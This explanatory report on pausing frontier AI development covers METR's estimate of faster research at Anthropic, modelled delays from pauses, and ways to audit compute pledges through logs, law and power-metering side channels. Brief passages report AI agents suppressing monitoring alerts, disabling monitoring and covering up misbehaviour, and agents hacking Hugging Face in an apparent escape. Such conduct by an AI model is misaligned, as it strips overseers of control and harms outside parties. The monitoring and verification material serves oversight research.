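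The second step also makes a large assumption, which the authors acknowledge. They treat experimental compute as the only limit on algorithmic research and leave out the supply of researchers. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research accelerate AI progress without more chips. If AI can replace or greatly multiply human researchers, the forecast no longer applies.

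### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears directly on that assumption. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, and the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

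Much of this depends on Anthropic's capability index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The calculation included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's published estimate, which left out some of these newer models, was 1.7.

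The result is fairly sensitive to the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

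METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index favors tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster than it is.

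If AI is speeding up algorithmic research, a run that starts late recovers more of the lost time. Suppose efficiency improved sixfold every six months instead of every year. The 100-day run would then take 58 days if it started 42 days late, so it would finish on its original date. METR measured gains in capability, not efficiency, so its twofold figure doesn't establish this rate, but it suggests that the sixfold estimate from 2025 may be too low for Anthropic in late 2026.

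### Why the studies disagree about compute

The researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by compute. Kaplan's figure of 10^26 FLOP is for training single models. Whitfill and colleagues also count experiments, and under their theory training runs could stay small as long as total R&D compute kept growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not a large increase in the number of experiments Anthropic ran, and the company's spending on R&D compute rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a theory that ties progress to compute alone, but it doesn't refute it.

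Barnett's result differs for another reason. He asked how much compute a successful idea took, while Whitfill and colleagues asked how fast all research advances when compute grows. A successful idea can take little compute even if finding it requires hundreds of failed experiments. It is also hard to separate the effect of compute from other causes in past data, because compute, staff and investment all grew together until 2025.

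Explanations of AI companies' acceleration also differ. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both could be right, since OpenAI was explaining its pretraining loss and METR was explaining the test scores of Anthropic's finished models.

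The most important disagreement for judging a pause is whether research is limited by compute or by skilled labor, human or artificial. If compute is the limit, a developer slows down by giving its researchers fewer chips. If labor is the limit, reassigning researchers or withholding the newest model from them is more effective. Postponing one training run doesn't by itself reduce the compute or labor available for research, so it can have little effect under either view.

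### Two to three days from a six-week delay

The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week pretraining delay like Anthropic's would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other R&D continues. Lifland, who reports the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI that helps with research speeds up the development of its successors. It starts with AI that automates software engineering, then moves to AI that automates AI research, and ends with AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. When the group tests a policy, it counts training, experiments and running AI systems as R&D compute, and compares the result with a baseline built on its members' median forecasts. Someone who expects AI to contribute less to research than those members do has no reason to accept the exact number.

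In the worked example, a 42-day delay left the developer 13 days late, about five times as long as the group estimated. The example gives the date on which one model is finished, whereas the group estimated when AI reaches a level of ability that depends on much more than that model. Both could be right. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the late model makes research 20% faster once it is ready. In the 13 days without it, the developer does research that would have taken just under 11 days with it, so its research ends up about two days behind.

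Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same modeling because they hold back every new model. Lifland estimates that if a developer always waited 14 days before using a new model for research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

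Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that the delays are this small because research continues with the last model that has finished waiting, which is only slightly worse than the newest. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not add the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. Their result doesn't independently support Lifland's, since both come from the same model.

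Amodei sees the delay very differently, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals. A company could well lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the most dangerous abilities arrive only days later. How much a company sacrifices is evidence of how seriously it takes its promise, but it is a poor measure of how much time safety researchers gain.

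### Giving up a large share of the compute

A developer could slow itself more by taking chips away from research for as long as the slowdown lasts, but even then the delay would be smaller than the size of the cut suggests. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a developer that gave up half of its compute would fall about three months behind where it would have been.

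This roughly matches the growth rates in the worked example. If capacity doubles every seven months and efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute doubles in about 2.8 months. A developer that loses half of its chips therefore needs about 2.8 months to return to its earlier level of effective compute, provided its algorithms keep improving at the old rate.

Whitfill and colleagues' theory implies a longer delay because it treats algorithmic progress as dependent on experiments. If compute doubles every seven months, a lasting 50% cut eventually sets the developer back by the full seven months.

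| Share of R&D compute given up | Setback at 13 months per 16-fold cut | Setback if algorithms depend fully on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| 85% | 9 months | 19 months |
| 95% | 14 months | 30 months |

Both columns assume that the remaining compute keeps growing as fast as before and that the cut lasts long enough to have its full effect. The first column also relies on comparing companies in two countries, which differ in more than their chips. Still, the table shows why a developer could give up three-quarters of its research compute and end up months behind rather than moving at a quarter of its former speed. A slowdown of several years therefore requires very deep cuts, or limits that tighten as capacity grows.

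A developer may also recover part of the lost time when the limit ends, by moving chips back to research or applying the methods it found in the meantime. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training alone could already turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a halt to pretraining might not delay the most important step at all.

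They would support such a limit anyway. Faster progress later does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained earlier, and progress may never speed up if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. The value of the time gained depends on what safety researchers can do with it, and they are unlikely to get much done in two or three days.

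## Checking compliance through records, auditors and law

Estimates of how much time a pause gains depend on the developer stopping the work it promised to stop. Public records rarely show whether it did, but an auditor with the right documents can usually tell. A developer that lies about having stopped takes a legal risk, though the lie is much easier to prove if the pledge was specific.

### What public records can establish

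Filings, contracts, permits and satellite images can show a developer's computing capacity, but they rarely show which jobs its chips ran. Release dates don't show this either, because a developer can withhold a finished model for months.

METR counted three unreleased models at Anthropic. The training run for the last of them ended in September or October 2026, according to The Indian Express, within weeks of Amodei's call for a slower pace. This broke no promise, since he had said that pacing would not halt training. But if he had promised a halt, nobody could have told from Anthropic's releases that a run was still going.

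Public records can disprove a claim more easily than they can confirm one. If a developer says it has stopped adding chips but a supplier reports deliveries to it, the developer has to explain the difference. But a lack of new models doesn't prove a developer's claim that it has stopped training.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the developer's training plan from before the pledge, with the start date and size of each run. Without it, the developer could invent a run and claim to have postponed it. To prove the plan's age without revealing it, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file before making the pledge. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone edited the plan.

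The auditor also needs logs of how many chip-hours each project used, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The software that assigns jobs to chips can record who ordered each job and how long it ran. Since the developer controls these logs, the auditor should compare the totals with suppliers' invoices.

AI agents, as well as people, may tamper with logs. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general covered in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The same month, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior, according to its *Updates*. An auditor should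 therefore ask for logs that the company's agents cannot edit.

The auditor also needs authority to interview staff in private, including people the company did not suggest. If a log lists a large job as "evaluation", the engineers who ran it can tell the auditor whether that is accurate.

### Auditing "no frontier pretraining between these dates"

Suppose that a developer with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents promises to do no pretraining run above 10^26 FLOP for 42 days. An auditor could proceed as follows:

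1. Before the period starts, agree in writing on what counts as pretraining, whether further pretraining of an existing model is included, and how to add up a run that the developer splits into parts.
2. Take a copy of the training plan and a list of every model in training, with its latest checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model).
3. List all the chips the developer can use, including rented ones, and check the list against invoices.
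4. Add up the logged chip-hours and find out how many the logs leave unexplained.
5. Inspect the code, data and loss records of every large job and of a random sample of small ones.
6. Interview members of the pretraining team about what they worked on.
7. At the end, compare the checkpoints with those from the start. When the next model is finished, check that its training records fit the dates.
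8. Publish the conclusion, the share of chip-hours left unexplained and any request the company refused.

The fourth step determines whether a hidden run was possible. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per chip per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

The developer has 1,000,000 × 42 × 24 = 1,008 million chip-hours in 42 days, so a hidden run would use 6.9% of them. The auditor has to account for more than 93% of the total to rule one out. If the developer doubles its capacity, the same run would use 3.4%, and the auditor has to account for more than 96%. New chips therefore make the promise harder to check even if the developer never trains on them. The auditor also needs proof that chips logged as idle were idle, since some equipment sits idle even at a developer that is short of compute.

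### Auditing "R&D compute below this level"

This promise is harder to audit because the auditor has to classify all of the developer's work, not just look for one large job. Suppose that the limit is an average of 330,000 H100-equivalents over a quarter of 91 days, and that the developer has 2,000,000. The limit comes to 721 million chip-hours out of 4,368 million. The auditor could then take these steps:

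1. Agree on the categories in advance, including where safety research, the company's internal use of its models and the generation of training data belong.
2. Establish the total from invoices, and add any research that the developer pays another company to run.
3. Sort the logged chip-hours by who ordered the work and what happened to the output.
4. Match the work for customers to bills that outside customers paid.
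5. Check a random sample of the jobs labeled as customer work, and apply the error rate to the whole category.
6. Count unexplained chip-hours as R&D, and compare the result with the limit.

The invented figures below show how much the last two steps can matter. The auditor finds that 1% of the supposed customer work was research.

| Chip-hours in the quarter | Developer's logs | After the audit |
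|---|---|---|
| R&D | 650 million | 782 million |
| Customers | 3,200 million | 3,168 million |
| Idle | 418 million | 418 million |
| Unexplained | 100 million | Counted as R&D |

The developer is 71 million chip-hours under the limit according to its own logs, but 61 million over according to the audit. The auditor has not proved a breach, since the unexplained 100 million chip-hours may have been harmless. The pledge should therefore state in advance whether the developer must prove compliance or the auditor must prove a violation.

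### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR saw some of the records a compute audit would need when it studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, although it was not there to check a promise. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff interviewed employees and saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, according to METR's report, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

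Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, and many of them did. METR wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

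Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that explaining the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This defense is reasonable for a study of research methods but would be weaker for an audit of a pause, because an auditor can report that no run exceeded a certain size and still keep the company's training methods secret.

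### The evaluators promised in September

McCandlish also said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of October 15, describes the terms for those evaluators. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

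These terms would suit an audit of a pretraining pause fairly well, because an auditor can measure a run in chip-hours without knowing the model's architecture. The ban on customer data would be a bigger problem for a limit on R&D compute, because the auditor has to check that the customers are real. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

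OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes their assignments. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training.

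Critics said this access fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

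The critics are right about the terms, since no ordinary employee works under such rules. But for a compute pledge, the narrow assignments matter more than the missing messages. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. With access to one reinforcement learning run, METR cannot rule out another elsewhere.

Short visits also limit what assessors can find. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or incomplete. Ordinary software can add up chip-hours quickly, but someone still has to judge what thousands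 of research agents were doing.

The companies also choose their evaluators. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A developer therefore can't pressure METR by withholding fees, but it could decline to invite METR back.

### The auditors due by December 31

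Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published on December 3. The companies are to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

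Under the accord, these auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave properly, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Checking compute is not part of the auditors' job, so a company could pass such an audit while breaking a promise to pause training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also have no common auditor or testing method. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the deadline may not bring it extra scrutiny.

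METR's embedded team at Anthropic is the nearest thing to a compute auditor. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether the company follows its safety practices, which could include a pause. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators monitor its published figures on compute allocation. But nobody has announced that METR or any other evaluator will certify a limit on training or R&D compute.

California does not require such an audit either. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates voluntary auditors with state credentials and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to admit auditors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors.

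### What a broken pledge can cost in court

A public pledge is usually not a contract, so people generally can't sue a company just for changing its mind. The company's main legal risk comes from misleading people, either by making a promise it never intended to keep or by claiming to keep a promise when it is not.

The wording of a pledge matters. Suppose one developer writes, "We will pace our development responsibly," and another writes, "We will do no pretraining run above 10^26 FLOP from January 1 to June 30, 2027." Both finish a pretraining run above 10^26 FLOP in March 2027 and tell the public that they have kept their word.

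**Investors.** Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, 15 U.S.C. § 77k, lets people who bought shares sue over an untrue or misleading statement of material fact in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

Companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission have a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts, under 15 U.S.C. § 77z-2. It can protect a company if the statement came with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't show that the company knew it was false. But subsection (b)(2)(D) excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a developer that describes a planned pause in its first prospectus cannot use this defense. Courts may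 still find that specific warnings made the statement harmless.

A lawsuit over the vague pledge would probably fail, because courts tend to treat such language as too general for investors to rely on. With the exact pledge, the developer could be liable under section 11 if it already planned the March run when the registration statement took effect. If it changed its plans later, the original statement was true and investors could not use section 11. They would then have to sue over the company's later claim that it had kept its word, under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, 15 U.S.C. § 78j(b), and Rule 10b-5. Those rules also cover statements outside a prospectus, such as essays, but investors have to show intent or recklessness.

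To bring a claim, investors must also have lost money. A developer that secretly trains a better model may be worth more, at least until the truth comes out, so the people with the best legal claim may have little reason to complain. Anthropic's prospectus also contains few promises they could base a claim on. By thezvi's reading, the company commits to embedded evaluators but makes the rest of pacing depend on the whole industry.

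**Customers and the public.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, 15 U.S.C. § 45, prohibits deceptive commercial practices. The Commission has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. Private individuals can't sue under this section. The Commission could easily prove the exact pledge false, but it would still have to show that the pause mattered to customers' choices. With the vague pledge, it would first have to establish what "responsibly" meant.

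State attorneys general can use similar laws. California's Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16, 2026, partly under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape despite assuring the public that it tested the models under strict controls and constant oversight. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

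The case may show how courts treat promises about AI safety. The state can compare an assurance of constant oversight with what happened, as it could with the exact pledge. But Bonta can also point to a company that OpenAI's agents hacked, whereas a secret training run might have no identifiable victim.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis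 of the bill.

That exemption would protect most versions of the vague pledge. The exact pledge is much more exposed to penalties if the developer presented the pause as a way to manage catastrophic risk. It has the most legal force if it is in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, because section 22757.15 also penalizes a developer for not following its own framework. But the developer can amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as thezvi notes, so a promise in the policy or in an essay does not automatically become part of the framework.

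The law's ban on false statements about risk may also not cover smaller models, however capable they are, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By Anthropic's own figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than that.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and they are capped at $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 13 minutes. Bad publicity and the evidence a lawsuit brings out would probably worry a developer more. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that,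 within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model contrary to its own safety commitments, and that OpenAI disputed the accusation.

The federal government opposes state AI laws of this kind, and a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them. The laws remain enforceable until a court rules otherwise, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*.

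### Who can safely report a breach

An employee may be the first person to know that a forbidden run is under way. SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. They apply when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. The list does not include newspapers. The employee can also sue the company for retaliation.

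These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs might not qualify. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees more broadly if they reasonably suspect a violation of law. Once a company's shares trade publicly, 18 U.S.C. § 1514A also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud.

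None of these laws protects someone merely for reporting a broken promise. An engineer who thinks the March run was irresponsible has only a disagreement with management at the developer with the vague pledge. At the developer with the exact pledge, the engineer can cite the run's size and date and a false public statement, which give a much better reason to suspect a violation.

Talking to an outside evaluator can also be risky for staff. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi thinks they could discourage others from speaking. To make its pause more believable, a developer could promise in employment contracts that staff may report any suspected breach to the auditor, even if the breach is legal.

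## Checking compliance by measurements in the data center

A developer's own staff and software produce the logs that an auditor checks, but the auditor can test some of those records against measurements. Chips draw power when they compute and exchange data when they train together, and the auditor can measure both with equipment that the developer doesn't control. Researchers designed most of these methods for treaties between rival governments, so some are more elaborate than a company's pledge would require, and few have been used outside the laboratory.

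### What the auditor has to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to verify rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The developer first declares its large clusters and what it used them for. The auditor then has to show that the declared chips did only the declared work, and that the developer has no undeclared chips.

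A developer that wanted to cheat would look for the weaker check. Suppose an auditor could catch 95% of false statements about known data centers but would find only 60% of secret data centers. The developer would then cheat in a secret data center, and improving the check on known ones would not raise the auditor's 60% chance of catching it.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, a developer explains enough of its chip-hours that too few remain for the forbidden work. It has four steps:

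1. The auditor counts the chips and measures how long each was active, for instance with an electricity meter on every server.
2. The developer lists the jobs it ran, and the auditor confirms a sample of them.
3. The auditor works out how many chip-hours those jobs needed.
4. The auditor subtracts this from the total. If the remainder is too small for the forbidden work, the developer can't have done that work on these chips.

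The third step is the hardest. The number of chip-hours a job needs is

declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

A modest error in estimating what fraction of their peak speed the chips run at can hide large training runs. A developer with a million H100-equivalents has 1,008 million chip-hours in 42 days. If its chips run at about a fifth of their peak speed, declared work of 1.45×10^27 FLOP accounts for all of those hours. If they run at a quarter of their peak, the same work takes only 806 million chip-hours, and the other 202 million are enough for three hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP each. An auditor can assume the higher speed to be safe, but an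 honest developer whose chips run at the lower speed will then be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues suggest two other ways to do the accounting. The auditor can estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power draw, although the energy used per operation varies with the kind of work. The auditor can also compare each job's pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern expected for that kind of job. Baker and colleagues think sensors outside the chips will always leave a margin of error, so these methods suit pledges under which a little undeclared work does no great harm.

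### Re-running a sample of the declared work

To confirm that a declared training job took place, an auditor can repeat small parts of it:

1. The developer keeps the job's code, data and checkpoints.
2. The auditor picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
3. A separate cluster starts from the first checkpoint in each pair and repeats the training up to the second.
4. If the results match closely, the developer probably did the work it declared.

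For customer service, the cluster answers a random sample of stored prompts again and compares the new answers with the old ones.

The auditor needs only a small number of samples to have a high chance of finding a false record. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take 6.9% of the chip-hours in the 42-day example. If the developer had recorded it as other work, 65 samples drawn in proportion to chip-hours would give the auditor a 99% chance of finding a false record.

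Re-running doesn't reveal jobs that the developer left off its list, so an auditor has to combine it with compute accounting. Re-running is also harder for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data as it trains.

A developer may object more strongly to handing over its code, data and model weights, which are its most valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. The auditor supplies and secures the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the room. Some chips also have built-in protections that let an outsider run an agreed test without seeing the data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic using these protections. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions.

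### Limiting the links between groups of chips

An auditor can also make large training runs impractical on some of the chips, so that nobody needs to find out what those chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this one of the more promising methods. The developer divides a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to everything else. Inspectors check the wiring and install cameras so that nobody can change the wiring unnoticed.

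This works because training and serving need very different amounts of communication. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and then exchange gradients, the corrections that each group has calculated for the model's parameters. Suppose that the model has a trillion parameters, each correction takes two bytes, and the link to the outside carries one gigabit a second. Sending one full set of corrections then takes

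2×10^12 bytes ÷ (1.25×10^8 bytes per second) = 16,000 seconds,

or almost four and a half hours. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange gradients about once a second.

Text for customers fits through the same link. If each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each token takes 200 bytes including overhead, the group sends 25.6 million bytes a second, a fifth of the link's capacity. A group could still train a model on its own, but at 4×10^14 useful FLOP per chip per second, it would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

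Limiting the links between groups of chips could partly resolve the dispute over chips bought for customers. A developer can normally move these chips to training with a software command. At a new site built with slow links between groups, it would have to rewire the building first, and inspectors could watch for that without seeing any code.

This assurance would leave the developer with less flexibility. Scher and Thiergart warn that strict limits on link speed might allow only text, because images and video need faster links. Researchers are also finding ways to train models across distant sites with less communication, so a limit that works now may be too loose in a few years. Slow links would also still let a group run AI research agents or generate practice answers for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere, since both are inference.

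### Why training has a rhythm and serving does not

All the chips in a large training run work on the same step at the same time. They first compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange gradients, which takes less. The next step starts only when the slowest chip has finished, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, each step takes between 0.7 and 2 seconds, computing fills 55 to 80% of that time, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

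Chips that serve customers have no common schedule. Each group answers its own requests, which arrive at random and take different lengths of time, so one group's power draw rises while another's falls. These independent swings partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, rather than in proportion to that number as synchronized swings do. For 10,000 chips, the combined swing is 100 times as large when they are synchronized as when each varies on its own.

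### Metering a whole building

Facility-scale power records are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. In each simulated data center, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power, and several small training jobs shared the rest. A program had to classify the large job as training or serving from five minutes of meter readings. It tracked the rhythm of the power draw, which sped up and slowed down, using a technique that researchers also use in sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

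When the operator hid nothing, the program detected at least 96% of the training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test, which looked for a fixed rhythm and could not follow a changing one as the program did, detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

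A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period is too high for continuous use, because each meter would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings into a single running test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training runs.

A bigger question is whether a real building would behave like the simulated ones. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the serving part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Some permitted work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, also has a rhythm, and so do the systems that manage a chip's power. An alarm from the meter therefore gives the auditor a reason to check the job records for that hour, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model.

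### Measuring individual chips

An auditor can get a more detailed signal by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current to one Nvidia H200 this way while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

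A program like this needs examples of training to recognize it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a program only to recordings of permitted work and had it flag everything else. The recordings, again from one H200, totaled 23.4 hours, including the training used to test the program. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. When it monitored the chip continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted into ordinary serving, typically within three seconds.

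It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the less than half an hour that the chip was serving, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 100,000 an hour across a million chips, so a large developer's auditor would have to combine readings or measure only a sample of chips.

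The method also depends on a complete set of recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out one permitted activity, the processing of customers' prompts, the monitor flagged all of it. In another test, the monitor was given a short recording of serving work from one day and flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Other faults in the recordings can keep the monitor from flagging training, without warning, so Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and then test the monitor with work they know to be training. The experiment used a single model with 168 million parameters. A company that serves many models and replaces them every few months would have to record new examples constantly.

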